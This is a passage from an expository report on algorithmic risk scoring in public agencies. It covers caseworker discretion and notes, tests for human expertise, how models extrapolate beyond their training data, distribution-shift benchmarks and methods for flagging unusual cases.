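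One of their examples is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008 about the removal of breastfeeding photos, the company allowed such photos. Its moderators then had to decide what counted as breastfeeding, including whether the baby had to be feeding at that moment and whether photos of older children qualified. They argued about the purpose of the rule and revised their criteria as each new kind of photo arrived. An automated nudity detector would have sorted the same photos by criteria it had learned from earlier ones.

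YouTube's system for deciding which videos could carry advertising wrongly rejected harmless content. It treated some videos by transgender people as sexually explicit, and some creators found that a video could earn money again once they removed the word "transgender" from its title. YouTube apologised after creators had lost income.

Alkhatib and Bernstein doubt that more training data would be enough. Culture changes, so older data may not cover new videos. Each additional characteristic also makes a combination rarer, so a dataset a hundred times larger might contain only one more person like the one in question. They recommend giving people a way to appeal instead. The system could show people the past cases it rates as most similar to theirs, so that they can explain the difference. A seasonal worker who saw that the other claimants worked all year would know to point out that she doesn't,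 though she might already have lost a month's payment.

The theory compares a model that can't think with an official who thinks carefully, but real officials may have only ten minutes for a file and apply the rule as mechanically as any model would. Discretion also allows prejudice to affect decisions, as Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge. A judge might dismiss cases against white defendants more readily, and if women ask for exceptions less often than men, even a sympathetic official will grant more exceptions to men.

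Agencies also have to know where to use discretion. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes a proposal by Pääkkönen and colleagues that designers identify the important sources of uncertainty in a system, because people's judgement is most needed there. That is sensible when the uncertainty is visible, but for the seasonal workers, the model gives a well-supported 0.30, and nothing in its output would prompt a caseworker to ask about their jobs.

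### What caseworkers write down

Some of what officials learn does reach the file, in their notes. Child welfare is a good place to study this because caseworkers often fill in a structured risk form and write notes about the same family. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) compared such notes with the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form that more than 30 US states have adopted. Earlier researchers had read the notes from 2,000 cases in Washington state and coded the risks described in them.

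The forms often omitted risks that were in the notes. Among cases whose notes described an unsafe home, 32 percent of the forms recorded no such risk. The figure was 27 percent for economic hardship and 23 percent for a lack of basic resources. Some forms also recorded risks that conflicted with the notes. When the notes indicated that a child could protect itself, 45 percent of the forms still recorded at least a moderate risk that it couldn't.

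These figures do not measure the form's accuracy, since the same caseworker usually completed both documents. Saxena and colleagues give the example of a caseworker who records on the form that sexual abuse took place, which gives a high risk, but writes in the notes that a parent has since made the child safe. Both entries are correct, but a model that received only the form would miss the parent's action. Each document covered risks that the other left out, so a model that received only the notes might also miss relevant information.

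In a later study, *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) found in case notes that some risks came from the child welfare system itself, such as heavy surveillance of parents who had little say in decisions. The risks also changed over the life of a case, so a score from any one date gave an incomplete picture. The researchers nevertheless warned against using notes to predict maltreatment, because notes have their own limitations and biases.

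In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding caseworkers' notes to risk assessment scores improved predictions for 277 families at an agency in the US Midwest. They trained models to predict whether children would return to their birth parents, using scores from two common risk assessments, the notes, or both. More than 80 percent of cases ended in reunification, so a model could achieve high accuracy by always predicting it.

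| Information used by the model | Overall accuracy | Non-reunified cases identified |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment completed by parents | 86.4% | 16.7% |
| Case notes | 70.2% | 35.7% |
| Both | 84.1% | 0% |

These results come from one type of model, a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The model identified more of the children who would not go home when it used the notes than when it used the assessment, but it still missed most of them, and a coin toss would have identified half. Adding the assessment to the notes did not help. The researchers concluded that notes contain useful context but are a poor basis for predicting outcomes.

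The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Judging by the size of the test sets, 16.7 percent is one family out of six, and 35.7 percent is five out of fourteen. The method also reduced each family's notes, which averaged about 3,300 words, to 19 numbers showing how much of the text concerned topics such as parenting classes or travel to visits. A sentence saying that a father had stopped drinking and one saying that he had started again could produce much the same numbers. Caseworkers and courts also partly decided the outcome, and the notes may not have included all their reasons.

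According to the review *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention*, models that use clinical notes can predict suicide risk better than models that use only structured data. Written records can therefore help with prediction, but given the result from the Midwest, an agency shouldn't assume that adding them will improve its scores.

### Language models that read case files

Language models can work from whole sentences instead of counts of topics, which should make it easier to recover the many details that structured records leave out. *Leveraging AI to Investigate Child Maltreatment Text Narratives* notes, for example, that structured child protection data in Australia limit what departments can report about types of maltreatment and the treatment children need.

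For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), Moon, Tamura and colleagues worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was keeping some families under supervision for too long. Each family has a service plan with goals, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The researchers used Llama 3.1, a language model they could run locally to protect the families' privacy, to find the case notes relevant to those goals. They then compared its answers with their own labels.

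The model could help show whether a family was making progress or had gone off course, provided that caseworkers had documented it. It missed developments that take social-work training to recognise, and those were the cases where caseworkers would have wanted help so that they could step in early. Other researchers have already adopted the method. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) uses a local language model to check whether a note records progress towards a given goal.

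So language models can recover some of the lost context, mainly facts that were written down plainly. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, which may do better at the harder judgements. The Canadian study tested whether the model could find relevant notes, but not whether reading them would make a risk score more accurate. No model can recover what isn't in the file. If nobody asked the claimants about seasonal work, for example, that information will be missing from both the notes and the features.

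### Testing whether officials know more than the record

An agency can test whether its officials' decisions contain information that the features lack. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that works even if the officials are less accurate than the model. Suppose an official suspended one of two claimants with identical features and paid the other, and only one of them was later found to have been receiving too much. If the official knew nothing beyond the features, she was as likely to have suspended the wrong claimant as the right one. The test therefore swaps the two decisions and counts the errors again. If swaps across many such pairs nearly always increase the number of errors, the official must have known something that the features didn't include.

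The test checks whether the outcome Y and the expert's decision Ŷ are independent once the features X are known. If the test rejects independence, no model trained on those features alone could capture everything the expert knows.

Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or intestines. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient to hospital. A standard risk score for this decision uses nine facts, including pulse and blood pressure, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was readmitted after an early discharge.

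By that standard, the physicians were right 55 percent of the time. They admitted 86 percent of patients, although only about 42 percent had one of these outcomes. A simple rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right 60 percent of the time. It still caught 98 percent of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99 percent for the physicians.

The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts. Swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have increased the errors in 42 pairs, reduced them in two, and made no difference in the rest. If the physicians had no useful information beyond those nine facts, the 44 pairs should have split about evenly, and the chance of a split at least this lopsided in their favour would be less than one in ten billion. The physicians were arguably less accurate than the score, but they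 clearly had useful information that wasn't in it. The test can't identify that information.

Experts can have information that an algorithm lacks and still predict worse than it does, because they use the information crudely or inconsistently. Alur and colleagues cite a study by Eren and Mocan (2018), who found that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected defeats for the state university's football team. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) therefore argues that agencies often ask whether people beat a particular algorithm on average, when it matters more whether human judgement can improve the best algorithm they could feasibly use.

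Identical pairs become scarce when a record has many features. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, get round this by grouping cases that "look the same" to every model the agency might realistically use. In such a group S, every available model f satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where α is a small number. In other words, within the group, no model's predictions have more than a weak linear relationship with the outcome. If an expert's predictions do vary with it, they add something. Combining them with a simple formula for each group then reduces the average squared error by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)², less a small allowance of 2α.

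The 100 claimants with identical records form such a group, with α equal to zero. Suppose a caseworker asks about their jobs and predicts an overpayment for the 80 who are not seasonal workers, 29 of whom were receiving too much. The covariance between her predictions and the outcomes is 0.29 − 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.05, so the guaranteed improvement in squared error is 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. The actual improvement is slightly larger, from 0.21 to about 0.194. Her answers would improve the model's predictions even though she would be wrong about 51 of the 80.

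When Alur and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays, the algorithms were better than physicians on average at detecting a collapsed lung. But the physicians' judgement improved the predictions for nearly 30 percent of patients, and the researchers could identify those patients in advance. Human judgement also added a good deal in cases where several models agreed, so agreement between models is a poor reason to skip a human opinion.

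Public agencies would find these methods harder to use than hospitals do. Both methods assume that the expert's decision doesn't change the outcome, and both require outcome data whatever the expert decided. A benefits office could meet the second condition by investigating a random sample of claims, including some that its caseworkers had approved. A court can't do this for the defendants it detains, because nobody can observe whether they would have come back for trial.

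## How models behave outside their training range

When a person's features lie outside the training range, nobody has measured the true risk for that kind of case, so the score depends on how that type of model extends the pattern in its training data.

### Beyond the highest value in the data

Suppose a benefits office trains a model on claimants who had between 0 and 6 employers in the past year, then uses it on a claimant who had 20. To keep the arithmetic short, the number of employers is the only feature. Logistic regression fits a straight line to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of an overpayment. Say the line is

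log-odds = −3 + 0.4 × employers.

For six employers this gives −0.6, which converts to a probability of 0.35. For 20 employers it gives 5, which is a probability of 0.99. The office has never checked anyone with more than six employers, so the 0.99 depends entirely on the assumption that the line continues. Most people with 20 employers might be film extras whose studios report every payment and whose true risk is 0.05.

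A range around the score might not reveal the problem, because the range can be narrower for a case with less evidence behind it. Suppose the office refits the line on bootstrap samples and gets slopes between 0.3 and 0.5, with every line passing through −1.8 at three employers. The scores then run from 0.29 to 0.43 at six employers, but only from 0.96 to 0.999 at 20, where there is less evidence. The lines are much further apart at 20, but they are all so high that the probabilities are all close to 1.

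A decision tree's score levels off outside the training range. The tree sorts the training cases into final groups, called leaves, and gives each new case the rate observed in its leaf. If the last leaf holds everyone with five or more employers, and the office had overpaid 28 percent of them, the score is 0.28 for five employers, for 20 and for 200. Methods that combine many trees, such as XGBoost, level off in the same way.

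This limit is easiest to see when a model predicts an amount. *TabularMath* (2026) tested models on tables derived from school maths problems, including questions whose answers lay beyond the training range. The tree-based methods, which cannot predict a number above the highest in their training data, got at most 0.2 percent of those questions right. An office that used trees to predict overpayments would never get a prediction larger than the largest overpayment in its records. Levelling off is less drastic for a probability, and it is correct if the risk stops rising after five employers.

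Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged. The output of such a network is made up of straight pieces, and beyond the last bend it follows a single straight line, much as logistic regression does. In 2019, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf explained why these networks can become more confident as cases get further from the training data. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, contrast this result with the behaviour of newer models.

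Outside its training range, a model can be confident in either direction. Two networks could give identical scores up to five employers and then diverge, with one continuing along the office's line and the other's log-odds falling by 0.2 with each further employer. At six employers their scores are 0.35 and 0.23, and a handful of past claimants could not show which is better. At 20 they are 0.99 and 0.02.

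The newer models are tabular foundation models, of which the best known is TabPFN. Its developers train it once, on millions of synthetic tables. An office then supplies its past claims and their outcomes together with a new claim, and the model returns a probability without any further training. Wu and colleagues analyse a simplified version of this process, in which past claims count for less the more they differ from the new one. For a yes-or-no outcome, their formula is

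p = (απ + Σ wᵢyᵢ) / (α + Σ wᵢ).

Here π is a starting probability and α is its weight. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if past claim i was an overpayment and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ shrinks towards zero with distance. Suppose π is the office's overall overpayment rate, 0.10, and α is 2. With six employers, the weights might add up to 20, with overpayments making up 6 of that, so p = 6.2/22 = 0.28. With 20 employers, where every past claim is distant, the weights might add up to 0.2, with overpayments making up 0.06 of that, so p = 0.26/2.2 = 0.12.

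| Model in the invented example | Score at 6 employers | Score at 20 employers | Recommendation at 20 (threshold 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.35 | 0.99 | Suspend |
| Decision tree | 0.28 | 0.28 | Pay |
| ReLU network with a late bend | 0.23 | 0.02 | Pay |
| Simplified in-context model | 0.28 | 0.12 | Pay |

The claimant's income depends on which type of model the office bought, although none of the models had data on people with 20 employers. None of the scores comes with a warning, including 0.12, which may be a more sensible guess than 0.99. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) note in *When to Trust a PFN* that models like TabPFN "can fail silently" when new cases differ from the examples supplied.

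Real in-context models follow the simplified version only loosely. In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, McCarter (2025) gave the original TabPFN two training points, one from each class, at −1 and +1 on a single feature. The model became less certain again below −1 and above +1, as the formula implies. Version 2 produced bumpy prediction curves.

Wu and colleagues tested three in-context models on rows from people, places or periods missing from the examples. The models' average confidence fell by about 5 percentage points. The drop was much larger in a gesture dataset, where TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for familiar sources and 0.51 for new ones. But in three other datasets, confidence was higher for the rows furthest from the examples, so an office couldn't rely on confidence to fall when a case was unfamiliar.

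TabPFN can have a limit similar to that of trees when it predicts amounts. *From Tables to Time* (2025) reports that version 2 struggles to continue a trend beyond the outcomes in its examples, and traces this to its training. The developers split each synthetic table at random into examples and test questions, so the answers usually lay within the range of the examples. Version 2.5 did better in *TabularMath*. Its predictions rose with the true answers beyond the training range, typically accounting for 76 percent of their variation, but it got only 7.8 percent of the answers exactly right.

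### Ordinary features in unusual combinations

A case can lie outside the training range even if each of its features is common. Suppose 3 percent of an office's 10,000 past claimants had several employers at once and 4 percent moved house often. If the two traits are unrelated, about 12 claimants had both. If 5 percent fostered a child, and this is unrelated to the other two traits, the expected number with all three is 0.6.

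Adding features makes this happen quickly. Four features with five possible values each allow 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or an average of 16 past claimants per combination. Eight such features allow 390,625, so at least 97 percent of the combinations must be empty. Real datasets can have far more features. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) uses a voting dataset with 380 features and about 37,500 training cases.

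Many combinations of features that are missing from the training data do no harm, because some are impossible and models can often estimate the others from what they have learned about each feature. The simplest logistic regression does this by adding up the effects. Suppose a claimant with neither several employers nor frequent moves has log-odds of −2.5, several employers add 1.5, and frequent moves add 1.2. The model then gives a claimant with both features log-odds of 0.2, even if the training data included no such claimant.

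| Claimant | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| Frequent moves only | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| Several employers only | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Both facts | 0.2 | 0.55 |

With a threshold of 0.30, the system recommends paying claimants who have only one of two characteristics, several employers or frequent moves, and suspending those who have both. That would be right if the two were separate signs of trouble, but a stagehand who tours with different theatre companies has both for the same innocent reason, which the model counts twice. A more flexible model could learn that the combination is harmless, but with only a dozen examples it might learn something false.

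### Cases that past decisions removed

Cases outside the training range can be common. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases that person. If judges have always detained people with four or more missed court dates, the training data include outcomes only for people with three or fewer, however many defendants with four or more come before the court. A model has to extrapolate to score those defendants. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also occurs in benefits offices, which don't learn whether the claims they never checked were correct.

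Selective labels can also distort scores inside the range. Suppose 100 defendants have three missed dates each. Judges release 20 of them, mostly people with a relative who promises to bring them to court, and 2 of the 20 fail to appear. The model learns a risk of 0.10 for this record. If 40 of the 80 detained defendants would also have failed to appear, the true risk for the whole group is 0.42. A court that released all 100 because of the low score would expect 10 missed appearances and get 42. In a benefits office, the model would more likely overestimate risk. Inspectors tend to pick claims that look suspicious, so the rate they find is probably too high for the claims they passed over.

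Past decisions can change outcomes as well as hide them. In an example from Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, an employment office gives extra support to certain job seekers, who then find work more easily. If the office later withdraws that support, a model trained on those job seekers' records will underestimate how likely similar people are to stay unemployed.

A randomised trial would solve much of this, but courts can hardly release defendants at random. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point to studies that instead use the random assignment of cases to decision makers. If one judge releases people whom a stricter colleague would detain, those people's outcomes supply some of the missing data. This method provides no outcomes for the kinds of defendants whom every judge detains.

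### The TableShift tests

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) provides the most widely used evidence on real records. It covers 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in areas such as health, credit and public benefits. For each task, the researchers trained models on one population and tested them on new cases from that population and from a different one. They compared 19 methods: ordinary baselines such as XGBoost, neural networks designed for tables, and methods meant to make models robust to a change of population.

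The losses below are for a carefully tuned tree-based baseline.

| Prediction | What differs in the new population | Points of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home equity loan | Estimated credit risk | 22.6 |
| Person on a low income has public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
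| Household receives food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
| Adult is unemployed | Education level | 1.3 |
| Worker's income is $56,000 or more | Region | 1.3 |

Methods that were more accurate on the population they were trained on also tended to be more accurate on the new one, with a correlation of 0.81. This figure pools all 15 tasks, so it partly reflects that some tasks are easier than others in both populations. Even so, it gives agencies little reason to choose a less accurate model in the hope that it will perform better on a new population.

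No method consistently beat the ordinary baselines. The methods designed for robustness tended to narrow the gap between the two populations, but by doing worse on the familiar one rather than better on the new one. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) summarises three other benchmarks, covering 22, 13 and 10 methods, in which specialised methods also showed no consistent advantage over ordinary training.

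Accuracy fell most where the overall frequency of the outcome changed most. The change in frequency and the model's accuracy on the familiar population together accounted for 99 percent of the variation in accuracy on the new population. Part of the explanation may be arithmetic, since a model that always predicts "no" is right 90 percent of the time where 10 percent of people have the outcome, but only 60 percent of the time where 40 percent do.

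In an exploratory analysis, TableShift linked the remaining losses more to a different mix of features than to a changed relation between features and outcome, but said this finding needed further analysis. Liu and colleagues, who used different tasks and methods, found that changed relations dominated most of the large losses they studied. It would be unsafe to assume either cause in a new place without checking.

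### Tabular foundation models under shift

Tabular foundation models now lead the standard benchmarks, which split past cases at random into training and test sets. A random split shows how a model would do on more cases from the same sources. An office that wants to know how the model would do in a new town has to leave whole towns out of the training data and test on those. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared both kinds of split on two datasets and found that using a split that didn't suit the task drastically changed the ranking of the models.

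TabPFN v2 did worse than tree-based methods in the first tests under shift. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models on nine datasets with a change of population. The tree-based methods CatBoost and XGBoost had average ranks of 2.00 and 2.25, against 4.25 for TabPFN v2. XGBoost's lead was smaller when only the mix of features had changed.

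Cheng and colleagues also tested what happens when features disappear, as they might if another agency stopped sharing its records. With a fifth of the features missing, average accuracy on yes-or-no tasks fell by 4.3 points for TabPFN v2, 3.5 for CatBoost and 7.6 for XGBoost. New features caused no such loss, but TabPFN v2 couldn't use them. If caseworkers began recording seasonal work, for example, the model couldn't use that information until the office had past claims that included it.

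*Beyond IID* tested later models on 142 datasets. Foundation models were competitive with or better than conventional ones on tables of up to 100,000 rows. They did worse on larger tables and on "grouped" tasks, where the test cases come from sources absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. Large size and grouping were the only characteristics that significantly predicted a poor ranking. Several of the researchers develop the models they tested, which makes the unfavourable findings more credible.

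The gap has since narrowed. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developer's own report on its September release, ranks the model first overall on a reduced version of the same benchmark. For tables of up to 100,000 rows, the model matches the best conventional models on grouped tasks and on predictions about later periods. When larger tables are included, carefully tuned neural networks still lead in both categories. The results on grouped tasks are not fully comparable, because Prior Labs gave its models a column identifying each group, which the original benchmark had often removed. But removing that column had put an earlier TabPFN at a disadvantage, so neither set-up is clearly fair.

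These rankings only compare models with one another, so even the top model could lose a lot of accuracy in a new place. Loza and colleagues measured this loss by running nine foundation models on three TableShift tasks, though two of the models needed too much computing power to run on the largest task. Every model did worse on the new population, losing between 0.003 and 0.060 in AUROC, which is the chance that a model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. As with older models, those that did better on the familiar population also tended to do better on the new one.

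Such small losses can be misleading, because AUROC measures only whether the scores are in the right order. If every score in a town is three times the true rate, the order may be perfect, but a fixed threshold will still produce many wrong recommendations. On the home equity loan task, one of the three, no foundation model lost more than 0.060 in AUROC, while the tuned tree-based baseline in TableShift lost 22.6 points of accuracy. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but an agency that uses a threshold should ask for calibration and error rates as well as AUROC.

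Some developers have tried to prepare the models for change. Helli and colleagues trained a version of TabPFN on synthetic tables whose relations between variables shifted over time. On 18 datasets with changes over time, 8 of them synthetic, its accuracy on later periods was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest competing methods. This substantial gain suggests that training on changing data can work where earlier robustness methods had failed.

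It did not carry over to other kinds of change. Nguyen and colleagues tested the same model on 14 datasets, some made from images, with shifts that were not mainly about time. Every shift that had harmed the standard model also harmed this one, and accuracy became measurably worse on three image datasets. The model was not designed for these conditions, but an agency often won't know in advance which kind of change it will face.

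### When an unusual case gets a good score

Many changes of population reduce accuracy only slightly. The TableShift baseline lost 1.3 points when it predicted incomes in another region. The benchmark probably overstates the usual loss, because it includes only tasks on which well-tuned models showed a statistically significant gap in accuracy between the original and new populations.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, in which the features change but the model performs as well as before. For example, an office might train a model on claimants aged up to 60 and then use it on 64-year-olds. If age has little to do with overpayments, the scores will be about as good for the older group. Models can even do well on tasks far from those they were designed for. McCarter tested the original TabPFN, intended for at most 100 features, on 57 tissue samples with 22,283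 gene measurements each. When the test samples came from a laboratory batch absent from the training data, every method did worse, but TabPFN almost matched logistic regression and beat the other two.

A wrong score may also lead to the right action. If the true risk for people with 20 employers were 0.50, logistic regression's 0.99 would be far too high, but both exceed the 0.30 threshold. The error would matter more in an office that ranks claimants by score, where 0.99 would put these people ahead of others with well-supported scores of 0.80.

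Small average losses can hide serious errors in rare cases. The benchmarks mostly test a model on a new population, whereas a claimant with 20 employers may be the only unusual case among thousands. Results for populations therefore can't show how often scores for individual out-of-range cases are wrong. An office that sent every unusual claimant to a caseworker would catch some serious errors, but it would also delay payments to people whose scores were correct.

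## Methods for flagging unusual cases

An office can use an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to find unusual cases for a person to review. The detector scores how much each case differs from the training data and flags the case if the score reaches a set threshold. Most detectors learn only from past cases that are all or nearly all ordinary, because agencies rarely have a good collection of unusual ones. Detectors measure difference from the training data in different ways, so one may flag a claimant that another does not.

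### Range and consistency checks

The simplest detector stores the lowest and highest value of each feature in the training data and flags anything outside them. If no past claimant had more than six employers, it flags the claimant with 20. It also catches typing errors, such as the age of 455 that *Explainable outlier detection through decision tree conditioning* (Cortes, 2020) gives as an example. But if that error had been in the training data, the check would accept any age up to 455.

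Cortes's method, OutlierTree, avoids this by leaving out the most extreme values when it calculates a feature's average and standard deviation. By default, it flags a number only if it lies at least 8 standard deviations from the average and at least 5.33 from the nearest ordinary value. In any distribution, at most 1/8² of values, or 1.6 percent, can lie that far from the average. For features such as earnings, where a few very high values are normal, the method can take logarithms first.

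A consistency check compares a case's features with one another. To check one feature, OutlierTree groups the training cases by the other features, much as a decision tree does, and looks for odd values within each group. In thyroid data, it flagged a patient with a hormone level of 10.6 whose record did not mention an overactive thyroid. Among comparable patients, 99.95 percent had a level of 7.1 or less. By default, OutlierTree looks for odd numbers only in groups of at least 50 cases, and for odd categories only in groups of at least 100, so groups defined by several features often have too few cases to check.

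### Distance from the centre

The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how features vary together. For a case with features x, it is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ holds the average of each feature and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair moves together.

Suppose an office standardises declared hours, h, and declared pay, p, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two have a correlation of 0.9, because people who work longer usually earn more. The formula becomes

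D² = (h² − 1.8hp + p²) / 0.19.

A claimant at (2, 2) has long hours and high pay, which gives D² = 0.8/0.19 = 4.2 and a distance of about 2.1. A claimant at (2, −2) has equally long hours but low pay, which gives D² = 15.2/0.19 = 80 and a distance of about 8.9. A range check would pass both, because each value is only two standard deviations from the average.

*Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) describes a common threshold for flagging a case, which is the squared distance that 97.5 percent of cases would fall below if the features followed a normal distribution. For two features, this is about 7.4, or a distance of about 2.7, so only the second claimant is flagged.

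Unusual cases in the training data can stretch Σ so much that other unusual cases no longer seem far away. A standard remedy is to calculate μ and Σ from only the half or three-quarters of past cases that lie closest together. *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data* (Costa and Hennig, 2026) extends this method. An office should check who is in the excluded cases, since they might consist largely of a legitimate minority such as the self-employed.

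The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that ordinary cases form a single cluster. If half the claimants work about 10 hours a week, half work about 40 and nobody works 25, a new claimant who works 25 hours is closest to the average and so gets the lowest score.

### Neighbours, random cuts and densities

A nearest-neighbour detector would flag that claimant. It measures the distance from the new case to every past case and averages the distances to the closest few, often ten. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) describes this as an indirect estimate of density, since a case with distant neighbours lies where past cases are sparse. Some ordinary groups, such as people with high earnings, are also sparse, so a variant called the local outlier factor compares the density around a case with the density around its neighbours.

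Distances become less informative as irrelevant features accumulate. A claimant who differs from a neighbour by one standard deviation on each of 25 unimportant features is 5 units away, while one who differs by four standard deviations on a single crucial feature is only 4 units away. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that which features matter depends on the unusual cases. The office has not seen those cases yet, so it can't just drop the unimportant features.

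An isolation forest uses random cuts instead of distances. Dietterich and Zemicheal (2018), in *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values*, set out the procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of past cases, typically 256.
2. Pick a feature at random and cut the sample at a random point between that feature's lowest and highest values.
3. Keep cutting each part in the same way until every case is alone. This produces one tree, and a forest usually has 100.
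4. Send the new case down each tree and count the cuts it passes. If its value lies outside the range of the cases at a cut, stop counting there.

Unusual cases take fewer cuts to isolate. The score is exp(−d/z), where d is the average number of cuts for the case and z is the number expected for a sample of that size. If z is 10, a case that takes 4 cuts scores 0.67 and one that takes 12 scores 0.30. A claimant with 20 employers is isolated at the first cut on employers. A claimant with long hours and low pay is isolated only after a tree has cut on both features, which may take many cuts when there are 30 features to choose from.

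A density model estimates how common each combination of values is. A Gaussian mixture, for example, describes the data as overlapping clusters, each with its own mean and covariance matrix. The score is −log p(x), where p(x) is the estimated density, so rarer combinations score higher. This works for the part-time and full-time workers, but a small, familiar group can have a low density too. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, warn that a detector may flag new members of such a group even though they are an essential part of the data.

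Li and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to explain why low density alone cannot show that a case probably comes from outside the training population. That probability depends on the ratio p(x | unusual)/p(x), and a density-based detector estimates only the denominator. Density also depends on how the office records a feature. If the office switches from recording pay to recording its logarithm, the density ranking of two claimants can reverse even though neither claimant has changed.

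### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a case's features into a smaller set of numbers and then approximately rebuilds the features from those numbers. The case's score is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt values. Developers expect the score to be low for cases like the training data and high for others.

In the hours-and-pay example, the simplest autoencoder would compress the two features into one number, the claimant's position along the line where hours and pay are equal. It would rebuild (2, 2) perfectly but rebuild (2, −2) as (0, 0), with an error of (4 + 4)/2 = 4, so it would correctly flag the second claimant. But it would also rebuild (20, 20) perfectly, and so miss a claimant whose Mahalanobis distance is about 20.5.

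*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a linear autoencoder can reconstruct an unusual case accurately, and so fail to flag it, at any distance from the training data. The paper's experiments found similar failures in more complex networks, far outside the data and in the gaps between clusters. An office that uses an autoencoder should therefore also keep a range check.

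*From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents OutFormer, a newer model that the office does not have to train. Its developers trained it on synthetic tables with labelled outliers. Some of these outliers had extreme values, while others broke the usual relation between features. The office supplies its ordinary past cases as examples, and the model scores each new case against them. OutFormer can miss cases that are unusual in ways the synthetic tables did not cover.

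### Scores from the predictor itself

A risk model already produces a number that might help identify unfamiliar cases. The most common measure is the maximum class probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the most likely outcome. It is 0.90 for a risk score of either 0.90 or 0.10, and reaches its minimum at a score of 0.50. This method flags cases where the maximum class probability is low.

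With only two outcomes, entropy and maximum class probability rank cases by uncertainty in the same order, so an office gains nothing by switching between them. The rankings can differ when there are three or more outcomes.

Both measure doubt about the outcome, not how unfamiliar the case is. They flag an ordinary claimant with a well-supported score of 0.50 but miss the claimant with 20 employers, whom logistic regression scored at 0.99. Li and colleagues give the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs, which may label a photograph of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog with great confidence if it contains features that separate the two animals.

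Disagreement within an ensemble is closer to what the office wants. A standard measure is the entropy of the models' average probability minus the average of their individual entropies. This is zero if five models all give a probability of 0.5, and about 0.26 bits if they give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. However, models can agree where they have no data, as the office's bootstrapped lines did at 20 employers. Li and colleagues add that disagreement shrinks as an office collects more ordinary cases, even though unusual ones still exist.

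Some detectors measure the distance between cases using the model's internal representations instead of the original features. These representations keep information that helped predict past outcomes. If the type of employment contract made no difference to past overpayments, the model may have discarded it, and a new type of contract will then not make a claimant register as unusual.

An office with examples of unusual cases can also train a model to recognise them. Li and colleagues found that this worked only when later unusual cases resembled the examples.

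### Categories and missing values

Most of these methods were designed for numbers, but administrative records contain many categories and blanks. If an office codes its regions from 1 to 12, a distance formula treats region 12 as very far from region 1, though the numbers are only labels. Ferrari and Nicolodi (2026), in *Moment-Based Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Mixed Data*, warn that such codes can determine a case's score.

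A common solution is to give each region its own yes-or-no column, but this can exaggerate rare categories. If 1 percent of claimants live in a region, a "yes" in its standardised column is about 10 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1 if half of them live there. Everyone from the smallest region might then be flagged. Gower's dissimilarity (1971) avoids this by counting any mismatch between two categories as 1 and any match as 0. It expresses numerical differences as a share of the feature's range and averages the results across features.

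Ferrari and Nicolodi measure how far each feature departs from its usual distribution, then add these departures using weights that allow for overlap between features. For a category, their formula reduces to 1/π − m, where π is the category's share of past cases and m is the number of categories. The result no longer depends on arbitrary codes, but if there are four regions, one with 1 percent of claimants still contributes 96 before weighting. The method also treats each feature separately before adding, so it would give (2, 2) and (2, −2) the same score for normally distributed hours and pay.

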